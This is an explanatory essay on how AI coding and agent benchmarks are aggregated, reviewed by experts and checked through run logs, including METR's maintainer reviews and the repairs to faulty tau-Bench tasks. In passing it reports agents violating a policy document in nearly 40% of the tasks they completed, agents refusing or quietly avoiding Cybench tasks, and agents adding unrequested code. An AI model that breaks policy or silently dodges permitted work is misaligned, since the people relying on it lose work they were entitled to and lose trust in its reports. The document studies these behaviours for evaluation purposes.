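Ordinary changes to a benchmark's data or scoring may affect its ranking much less than changes chosen to alter it. In *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark where eight models build interactive data dashboards, removing any one topic moved no model by more than two places and reversed the order of at most two of the 28 pairs of models. Three ways of combining the results also gave the same order. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) studied leaderboards built from people's preferences between pairs of answers. It found that altering under 1% of these comparisons could change the top model if the comparisons were chosen for that purpose.

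### What voting theory implies for benchmarks

Some benchmarks avoid the problem of scales by using only the ranking of the models on each task. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, as in social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual rankings into a collective one. A common rule is the win rate, which is the share of a model's comparisons with other models, across all tasks, that it wins.

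Zhang and Hardt illustrate a weakness of the win rate with nine tasks and three models, here called P, Q and R. They then add a fourth model, S.

| Tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 5–7 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 8–9 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

At first P and Q tie with ten wins each, and R has seven. Then a new system is added. Q beats it on all nine tasks and P beats it on six, so Q now leads P by 19 wins to 16 (the paper gives P 17, an error that does not affect the order). The new system breaks the tie even though P and Q compare the same way on every task as before.

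In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule of this kind can avoid every such defect. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks, no way of combining rankings of three or more models can meet all of these conditions:

- No single task dictates the overall ranking.
- If every task puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
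- The rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

Win rate breaks the third condition. Arrow's theorem doesn't show that any particular leaderboard will change when a model joins, or how often that happens. As Zhang and Hardt point out, it also doesn't apply to averages of scores. Adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages, but averaging requires assuming that a point on one task is worth a fixed number of points on another.

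Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, respond by giving up the fourth condition, because real metrics do not produce every possible combination of rankings. They treat metrics as the voters and use pairwise majority, which puts one model above another if more metrics favour it. This rule can go round in circles. On the formal logic questions of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, they compared three models on accuracy, response time and answer length, with faster and shorter counting as better:

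| Model | Accuracy | Seconds | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

A search found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but cycles were uncommon overall. Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with many combinations of metrics, and majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The ranking is guaranteed to be consistent if the models can be arranged in a line, for example from small to large, so that each metric's scores peak at one point and fall with distance from it in either direction.

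Majority voting always gave a consistent ranking with three versions of accuracy, and did so in 81% of cases with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. So the method works best when the metrics nearly duplicate each other, which is also when combining them loses the least information. Where no consistent ranking exists, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other. If there is none, they report the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it.

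Majority voting needs no common scale because it ignores the size of every difference, but this means it can hide a failure just as well as an average can. System A beats B on two of the three requirements, so it wins the vote, and it would still win if it never documented anything. Among the language models, GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and a fraction of a byte shorter, even though it is 25 percentage points less accurate.

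Voting rules have practical advantages. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports that they can be more robust than Elo, the chess rating system, which predicts who wins from past results. In a later comparison, *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026), Elo reliably recovered the right order from limited data, though a newer voting-based method did significantly better on agents that play Atari games. Both methods were judged by how well they recovered a ranking that the experimenters took as correct, but it is disputed whether a multi-part objective has one correct ranking.

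Win rate is also hard to rig. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculated how many of 24 tasks a developer would have to train a model on to move it to the top of a leaderboard, assuming the training fully succeeds on each chosen task. The median model would need training on 22 tasks under win rate and 13 under a plain average.

### Profiles, Pareto comparisons and thresholds

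The simplest alternative is to publish a profile, which lists the score for each part. Finland leads the technology index with a total of 74 on the handbook's scale of 0 to 100, but it scores 100 for telephones, electricity and university enrolment and only 19 for patents. Profiles lose the least information, but readers still have to weigh the parts themselves and may do so carelessly or without noticing.

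A Pareto comparison needs no weights, and ranks one system above another only if the first is at least as good on every part and better on at least one. It cannot rank A against B, but it would rank a system C that scored 70% on each requirement below B. Dropping C could still be a mistake, because if its failures all fell on the same changes, its joint success rate would be 70%, while B's could be as low as 25%. The comparison should therefore include the joint success rate as a separate part.

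Pareto comparisons also rank fewer pairs of systems as the number of parts grows. If two systems were equally likely to do better on each of k parts, and the results on different parts were independent, the chance that one system would do better on all of them would be 2/2ᵏ, which is 25% for three parts and about 6% for five. In practice, strong systems tend to be good at several things, so Pareto comparisons should rank more pairs than this.

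Minimum thresholds settle more cases. A threshold of 70% on every requirement excludes A and admits B, and the maintainers can then rank the remaining systems by average or joint rate. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but a rule such as "we will not use an agent that documents fewer than 70% of its changes" is easier to debate than a weight of 0.2.

With a threshold, a small measurement error can change the verdict. Suppose B's true rate is 75% on each requirement and the maintainers test 100 changes. B still has about a 10% chance of scoring below the 70% floor on any one requirement. If the errors are independent, it has more than a one-in-four chance of failing at least one of the three. Testing more changes would reduce this risk, as would rejecting a system only when its score is clearly below the floor.

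### The case for a single number

The argument for a composite score is that it helps people choose between systems. A developer can release only one of twenty versions, and a buyer comparing thirty models on ten scores each will not study all 300 figures. The OECD handbook says that composites are easier to interpret than many separate indicators and make progress easier to follow over time. It also warns that they "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if their construction is not transparent.

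Most decisions involve choosing a system for one purpose, and a general ranking is only one way to make that choice. Maintainers with a technical writer might sensibly choose system A, which leaves out documentation, while a team without one would do better with system B. A public leaderboard with fixed weights ranks the systems the same way for both teams. If the evaluators also publish the results for each requirement on each case, each team can apply its own minimum scores and weights, calculate how often a system meets all its requirements, and still have a single number to decide by.

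Anyone who publishes a ranking can check how much it depends on the choice of datasets and ranking method. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026), which compares models that turn text into numerical representations, tests whether each model keeps its rank when either one changes. It gives its strongest recommendation only to models that pass both tests, and makes no recommendation for languages with too little data.

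## Expert review of finished work

No method of combining scores can account for a requirement that nobody measured. The maintainers can still check for it by reading the agent's changes and deciding whether they would accept them, as they do for any contributor. This is a form of case review, which means closely examining individual outputs against the whole objective.

### How a review works

Evaluators start with outputs that the benchmark has already scored, so that they can compare each test result with a reviewer's verdict. They recruit reviewers who know the standards the work has to meet, which for a code change usually means the project's maintainers. The reviewers accept each change or ask for more work, and record the main reason for each rejection. If maintainers reject a passing change because of a bug, the tests need improving. If they reject it because nobody could maintain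 it, the benchmark has no indicator for maintainability.

Reviewers should not know who wrote each change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of code reviewers about changes that had passed a project's automated checks. For a change that only added tests, 79.5% said they would probably accept a human's version without asking for more explanation, compared with 61.5% for an AI's version. The drop was largest for changes that reorganise code without altering its behaviour. The answers concern hypothetical changes, and some of the extra caution may be sensible if reviewers have learned that AI code passes tests more easily than it passes inspection. But in a study of whether AI code is worse, reviewers' expectations that it is worse could bias the results.

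Evaluators also need to know how often the reviewers reject good work. They can measure this by mixing in changes that people wrote and the project accepted. If the reviewers reject three in ten of those, then their rejecting three in ten of the agent's changes is no evidence that the agent's work is worse.

Counting how many of an agent's changes projects merge into their main code takes much less work than expert review, but many of those merges involve no review. In a sample of 2,019 AI-assisted changes in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), the person who submitted the change also merged it in 95% of cases, and in 90% no other account had approved it. Changes can also go unmerged for reasons that have little to do with their quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 fixes by five coding agents and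 attributes some of the unmerged ones to workflow and timing.

Even careful reviewers cannot learn everything by reading code. To find out how fast a program is, for example, someone has to run it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports new measurements of 30 merged changes that were supposed to make programs faster. Eighteen delivered the promised gain, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Expert review therefore works best alongside tests.

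### METR's review of 18 issues

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, is an early comparison of test results with expert judgement. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis, to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average and had written tests that the agent could not see. The agent's changes passed all of these tests in 38% of runs (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points).

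METR staff picked one run at random for each issue, had time to review 15 of them, and judged none ready to merge. However, only 4 of the 15 had passed the tests, so the evidence that passing changes are not ready to merge comes from those four. Even if half of all passing changes were ready to merge, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four was.

The reviewers checked each change for five kinds of fault:

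| Fault | Failed the tests (11 changes) | Passed the tests (4 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality faults, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

The 89% excludes two changes that needed no documentation. All 15 changes had at least three of these faults. Apart from faults in the main function, the changes that passed the tests had about as many faults as those that failed. This is weak evidence against the argument that the parts of a goal improve together, because one column has only four changes.

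METR had told the agent to run the project's formatting checks, but three of the four passing changes still had formatting or type errors. The documentation faults are easier to explain, because the instructions did not mention the project's documentation and the agent would have had to infer that requirement from the surrounding code, as a new contributor would.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers took. One passing change added a function for cutting up text that contains emoji. It worked, but it duplicated existing code and checked its inputs unnecessarily, and the reviewers estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes. Neither a pass nor a verdict of "not mergeable" showed how much work remained. METR calls these estimates very rough.

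The reviewers did not maintain either project, knew that an AI agent had written the code, and did not apply the same review to any accepted changes written by humans. Both projects also have unusually high standards, so the agent might have done better on other projects.

### Maintainers review 296 changes

METR (2026) dealt with most of these weaknesses in a second study, published in March. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 Python problems. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the tests.

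METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that some changes came from humans, but METR did not tell them which ones, or that the projects had already accepted them. They reviewed everything on GitHub, as they normally do, but could not run automated checks because the code was an old version, though METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. This instruction favours the agents, and even this review therefore leaves out one of the five requirements in the running example.

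The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure:

adjusted acceptance rate = observed acceptance rate / 0.68

A model whose work maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%, meaning that they accept its work half as often as human work that had already been merged. The test scores need no adjustment because every human change passes the tests.

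On average, the share of changes that passed the tests was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. The averages behind these gaps follow from the two figures. If T is the average test pass rate and M the average observed acceptance rate, then

T − M = 34.9

T − M/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M × (1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so M, the share of attempts that maintainers accept, is about 23%, and T, the share that pass the tests, is about 58%. Adjusting for noise raises the acceptance rate to 33%. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing changes even after this adjustment, but on these averages the share is a little over 40%.

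The maintainers rejected changes for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or not fixing the issue at all. The mix of reasons differed between models. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

This difference was large enough to change the ranking. METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks on which the model would have a 50% success rate.

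| Model | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

GPT-5 ranks second when graded by tests and joint last when graded by maintainers, the same reversal as in the first section's hypothetical example of agents A and B. The time horizons are unstable because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond it. The order of models whose horizons are two minutes apart therefore means little, but the best model's drop from 50 minutes to 8 is much harder to attribute to noise.

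### What the 68% adjustment assumes

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that all the rejected human changes were good, and that reviewers make mistakes only by rejecting good work. Suppose instead that they accept good changes with probability a and bad changes with probability b. If a share q of the changes is good, the acceptance rate r is

r = aq + b(1 − q)

and therefore

q = (r − b) / (a − b)

METR's adjustment assumes that maintainers never approve a bad change (b = 0). For changes that passed the tests, r is about 0.39, so under this assumption a little under 60% of them are good. If maintainers approve one bad change in ten, the share falls to about half. The nine merged changes that were meant to improve speed but didn't suggest that b is above zero in practice. If so, METR's adjustment slightly overstates the share of the agents' changes that are good.

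The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on only 47 human changes. The true rate could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 does not include this uncertainty. The existence of the gap is much more certain than its size, since the gap would vanish only if maintainers accepted just 39% of human changes, the same share as for AI changes that passed the tests.

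A maintainer might also have recognised a human change that the project had already merged. That would raise the 68% and make the gap look too large. If a project's standards have risen since it merged the change, the 68% could instead be too low and the gap look too small.

The maintainers' strictness about details explains part of the original 34.9-point gap, but most of the gap remains under a more lenient standard. The maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, and put 85% of them at least 80% of the way there, so many of the rejections seem to concern final details. METR therefore tried counting a change as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer rated it above 80%. Before any adjustment, the test pass rate was still 23.8 points higher than the success rate under this standard.

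METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. That assumption may be wrong, because OpenAI found unfair tests in this family of benchmarks. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing changes for METR, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. If one in 27 of all the failing attempts deserved acceptance, the observed acceptance rate would rise by less than two percentage points. The 31 changes were not a random sample, but the tests would have to reject valid work far more often than this to close the gap.

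### Why the slower trend is weak evidence

Test pass rates also rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but this difference has a standard error of 5.5 and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the difference is real, benchmark scores overstate progress more with each new model. The trend is based on only five models. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rates rose faster than test pass rates.

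Dividing acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust them also makes their rise about 47% steeper. Without this adjustment, test scores rise faster than acceptance rates by 15.5 points a year (standard error 4.6), a difference that would be statistically significant.

METR doesn't claim that the gap reflects a fixed limit on what agents can do, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and style. The agents had one attempt at each issue, whereas human contributors usually receive comments and revise. The human changes in the comparison had already been reviewed and revised, so the 68% acceptance rate applies to revised work rather than first drafts. The study doesn't cover any model later than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

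### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's blind review with models released in 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 tasks, writing down what a change must achieve before they would merge it. A change that misses any essential requirement scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted average of all the criteria it meets. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at launch, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks.

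One task was to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. Ordinary tests of the program's output would miss this fault because the user would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, the message would be split between two places. The task's author made sending every line through the function an essential requirement.

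Unlike in METR's study, maintainers in FrontierCode set the criteria in advance, and tests and language models then apply them. This method would miss a fault that no criterion anticipated, though a maintainer reading the change might spot it. The overall scores also mix failures on tests with failures on other requirements, so they provide no figure comparable to METR's 24.2 points. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that Cognition's leaderboard now shows version 2.0, so these scores are not current.

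Some faults that maintainers dislike persist in newer models' work. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) covers 6,728 test-passing changes for SWE-bench Verified from 18 models, including several released after METR's five models. An automatic measure flagged 3,753 pieces of code as unneeded. Of these, 43% were outside the parts of the program that the human developers had changed, and the rest added behaviour nobody had requested or checks that served no purpose. Maintainers might accept much of this code, so the count cannot be converted into a rejection rate.

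The gap between test results and expert review can also be small when reviewers judge fewer parts of the objective. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to security faults, an expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing repairs incomplete. The expert checked whether each repair enforced the security requirement in general, beyond the attacks in the tests, but did not assess readability or documentation.

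### When the original authors grade the research

Software tests check at least part of what maintainers want, but nobody can write a test in advance for whether a paper on an open-ended research question is original or its argument sound. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the main question from a paper that was not yet public, gave it to an agent, and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same question.

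They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access.

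The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who answered beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

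The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personality traits received a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, objected that the agent had concluded that no such signal could work after a few had failed. David Africa, who reviewed the other, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both complained about the writing. A benchmark that checked only whether the experiments ran would have passed both projects.

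A lack of feedback, which limited METR's study, doesn't explain these results, because the agents could have their drafts reviewed by AI tools. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the authors later made, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This doesn't show that AI reviewers could replace the experts because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

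These two cases show that an agent can complete the engineering of a research project and still produce a paper that experts reject, but they are far too few to estimate how often this happens. Before the runs, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that was right and the cases were independent, there was a 49% chance that both papers would fall short, so the result hardly counts against the estimate. A further run on the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had similar weaknesses. This makes it less likely that one model or one faulty tool caused the problems, but the run did not test a new research question.

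The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have favoured their own approach to the question. They did not grade comparable human papers, so there is no human baseline like METR's 68%. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they released the reviews so that others could check them. These biases would matter more if the papers had been borderline, but both reviewers were confident in scores near the bottom of the scale. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

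### How much experts disagree

Kirgis and colleagues turned to the original authors partly because ordinary conference review is inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

Those two figures are consistent. Suppose that each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and that they disagree on 25. Then each committee rejects about 12 or 13 of the papers the other accepts, or half. If both had accepted 25 papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5 on average. The committees agreed more than chance would predict, but a single acceptance is still weak evidence that a paper is good. It is even weaker if a developer submits many AI-written papers and reports only the ones accepted.

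METR's study cannot show how much its maintainers disagreed with one another, because the two from scikit-learn divided the changes between them, and Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The large gap for pytest may mean that agents write worse code for that project, or that its one reviewer was stricter. Having two maintainers per project judge some of the same changes would have helped to separate these explanations.

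Experts can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the reason. Kirgis and colleagues all regarded the agents' papers as failures, but some blamed a lack of creativity and others blamed poor reasoning or a tendency to fixate on an early idea. They could not settle this from the finished papers, which did not show what the agents had tried and abandoned.

When experts are scarce, evaluators can send them the cases on which other raters disagree. For *SecProbe*, each of 353 repairs received two ratings out of 100, and a security expert examined the 41 whose ratings differed by more than 20 points. The expert judged 29 of those incomplete. This method saves a great deal of expert time, but it cannot catch a fault that both raters overlooked, so experts also need to review some of the cases on which the raters agree.

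## Review of the record of each run

Log analysis is case review applied to the log of a run, which records what the agent tried, abandoned or damaged before it submitted its work.

### What a log contains

In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, such as the task, the rules and the list of tools. Execution is a loop in which the model writes some reasoning, takes an action such as running a command, and receives the result. A run may have a few of these steps or thousands. The outputs are the final submission and its grading, including the grader's instructions and verdict.

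A log of the coding agent's run would show whether it copied its repair from the project's version history or did any harm during the run. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of web agents that had to obey a policy document. In that study, the agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

Reviewers can also use logs to find failures that the test environment may have caused. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, used language models to search 1,634 logs from three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, so the obstacles did not cause all of these failures. Changing the environment and rerunning the test gives better evidence of the cause. When the research lab Transluce installed missing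 Python packages in a cybersecurity test, performance rose by 10%.

Time limits are another common obstacle. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, ended because time ran out. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one agent program than with another, but most of that gap closed when both had up to 32 times as long. The gap was therefore mostly in speed, which matters to some users but is easy to mistake for skill.

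### From a question to a rubric

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure based on current practice among evaluators. An evaluator defines the purpose, organises the logs, explores them, refines the question, builds an automated search, validates it and uses the results. In the worked example, scores on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity puzzles, were unexpectedly low, and the researchers wanted to know whether something had gone wrong with the test.

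Kirgis and colleagues condense the work into four principles. They recommend that the evaluator first choose whether to check an inference about capability, usefulness or safe use, because that choice determines which mistakes matter. If the maintainers want to know whether an agent ever deletes a branch of their code, the search should miss as little as possible, since they can easily dismiss a few false alarms. False alarms and missed cases both matter when the maintainers want to estimate how much a missing tool lowers the pass rate, because either can distort the estimate.

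The evaluator next checks that the record is complete. An evaluator cannot tell whether a shortcut broke the rules without seeing all the rules, which may come from several places. On one web-search benchmark, the task required agents to return a blank answer if they found nothing, while the agent software required an answer with a marker set to "false". Some models returned an explanation and lost marks, and an evaluator who read only the benchmark's instructions would have blamed the models.

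Gaps in the record are especially dangerous when a language model reads the logs, because it may give a verdict anyway. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this by inserting faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A small model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four kinds of fault. It was guessing, because none of those faults changed the reply, and it flagged the correct runs with the same text just as often. When the model saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it separated the faulty runs from the correct ones perfectly.

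Even with a complete record, evaluators cannot read everything, so Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling passes and failures, long and short runs, tasks with erratic results, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. In the Cybench logs, they saw agents that called a step too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed others worded differently.

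They therefore narrowed the question to refusals and wrote a rubric for labelling each run. Its four categories were no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. A language model acting as a judge then applied the rubric to whole runs, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials the judge sometimes continued the puzzle instead of grading the run, so they clarified its instructions. They also recommend having a judge cite the passages that support its label, which makes false claims easier to spot.

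Dubois and colleagues did this with Inspect Scout, a free software library that filters logs, applies rubrics to them and compares the resulting labels with human labels. Docent, from Transluce, searches thousands of logs for behaviour that an evaluator describes in words. These tools save a great deal of reading, but the evaluator still has to choose the question and check the labels.

### Checking the labels against people

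To find out whether a judge's labels are right, evaluators compare them with people's labels on held-out cases, meaning cases that nobody used to refine the rubric. Kirgis and colleagues give figures for GPT-5, which they asked to find faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 customer-service tasks. They also labelled the tasks themselves:

| | People: faulty | People: sound |
|---|---|---|
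| GPT-5: faulty | 23 | 12 |
| GPT-5: sound | 2 | 13 |

Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds:

precision = 23 / (23 + 12) = 66%

recall = 23 / (23 + 2) = 92%

GPT-5 is useful here as a first filter, since people could check 35 tasks instead of 50 and miss only two faulty ones. If they relied on GPT-5 alone, they would discard 12 sound tasks.

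Precision also depends on how common the problem is. GPT-5 flagged 48% of the sound tasks. If only 5 tasks in 100 were faulty and it made mistakes at the same rates, it would flag about 5 faulty tasks and 46 sound ones, for a precision of 9%. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating a judge on a balanced sample, which finds both kinds of mistake efficiently, but the precision measured there will be far higher than the judge's precision on rare behaviour. To measure recall, evaluators also have to include cases that the judge did not flag.

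The human labels also need to be collected carefully. Kirgis and colleagues checked the tasks by hand after the models had produced a first set of labels, and those labels may have influenced their judgment. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) used a better design, in which three experts labelled 100 runs with the same information as the judge but without seeing its verdicts. They also labelled whether the simulated user had behaved plausibly, since an agent can fail because the user's messages make no sense.

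The refusal judge achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 out of 1 on 400 runs. But the researcher supplied the correct labels, and the team then widened the definition of indirect refusal and tested the new version on the same set, so the set was no longer held-out. The new definition includes agents that give up and claim the puzzle is unsolvable. An agent that correctly reports a broken puzzle might therefore count as refusing, which would hide the kind of environmental fault that the analysis was meant to find.

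### Relating labels to outcomes

Once the labels are good enough, evaluators can ask how the behaviour relates to success. Suppose that a tool is missing in 40 of the coding agent's 100 runs. It succeeds in 8 of those and in 30 of the other 60. The risk ratio compares the two success rates:

risk ratio = (8/40) / (30/60) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4

The agent is 40% as likely to succeed when the tool is missing as when it is available. If the judge overlooks 10 of the 40 affected runs, including 2 successes, the ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.44, which makes the problem look slightly smaller than it is.

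A risk ratio does not show that the missing tool caused the failures, because the tool may be missing mainly on hard tasks. Similarly, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that agents that corrected a mistake during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Self-correction may help, or easier tasks may make both correction and success more likely. Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing runs on the same task, but only an experiment, such as restoring the tool and repeating the runs, can properly test the cause.

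### Faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

In τ-Bench Airline, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and changes them according to a written policy. Companies need such an agent to succeed every time, so *τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it made n attempts and c succeeded, the estimate for that task is

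C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has a success rate of 75%, but its pass^5 is only 6/56, or 11%.

Kirgis and colleagues examined runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They began with tasks on which agents almost never succeeded, or on which more capable agents did relatively worse, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. They used these tasks to write a rubric. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read failed runs alongside the policy and the official answer, and judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand.

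The review found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy, for example by including a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions, such as a request to cancel a reservation that didn't specify which one. The other eight had database or grading errors, including an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin. With the 25 removed, the average pass^5 across the models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

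Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark hid about half of the agents' capability. The faults are real, but this conclusion depends on the assumption that the 25 removed tasks, if repaired, would be about as hard as the rest. The averages of 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the remaining 25 imply that agents scored about 1.6% on the removed tasks, since (40.0 + 1.6)/2 = 20.8. Removing tasks that almost all agents fail raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty, and the 40.0% describes only the tasks that remain. If someone repaired the 25 tasks, the average over all 50 could in principle be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

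The number of faulty tasks is also somewhat disputed. A separate audit by researchers at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which appear in both audits. Removing only those 20 would give an average of 33% to 35%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and Kirgis and colleagues both treat conflicting or ambiguous instructions as a flaw in the test, but *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark of data-processing tasks, kept its ambiguous descriptions because agents should be able to handle ambiguity. Real customers sometimes do not say which reservation to cancel, and a good agent would ask. But the task is unfair if the simulated customer cannot answer.

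The rubric was also one-sided, because judges using it had to stop if a run had passed. They could find correct work that the benchmark had marked as failed, but not faulty work that it had marked as passed, so any correction based on their reviews could only raise the scores.

Repairing tasks avoids some of these problems. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and kept them in the benchmark. Nineteen of the 28 were classed as hard, so removing them would have made the benchmark easier. Some repairs made the tests stricter. Across 19 agents, scores moved by up to 12 points, and the two weakest agents scored lower. The ranking barely changed, although one agent rose three places. The correlation between the old and new orders was 0.96. Repair takes more work than removal, and it is impossible when nobody can establish the right answer. *ELT-Bench-Verified*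 removed 30 columns of official answers because pairs of experts agreed on them only 57.8% of the time.

### Agents that give way to persuasion

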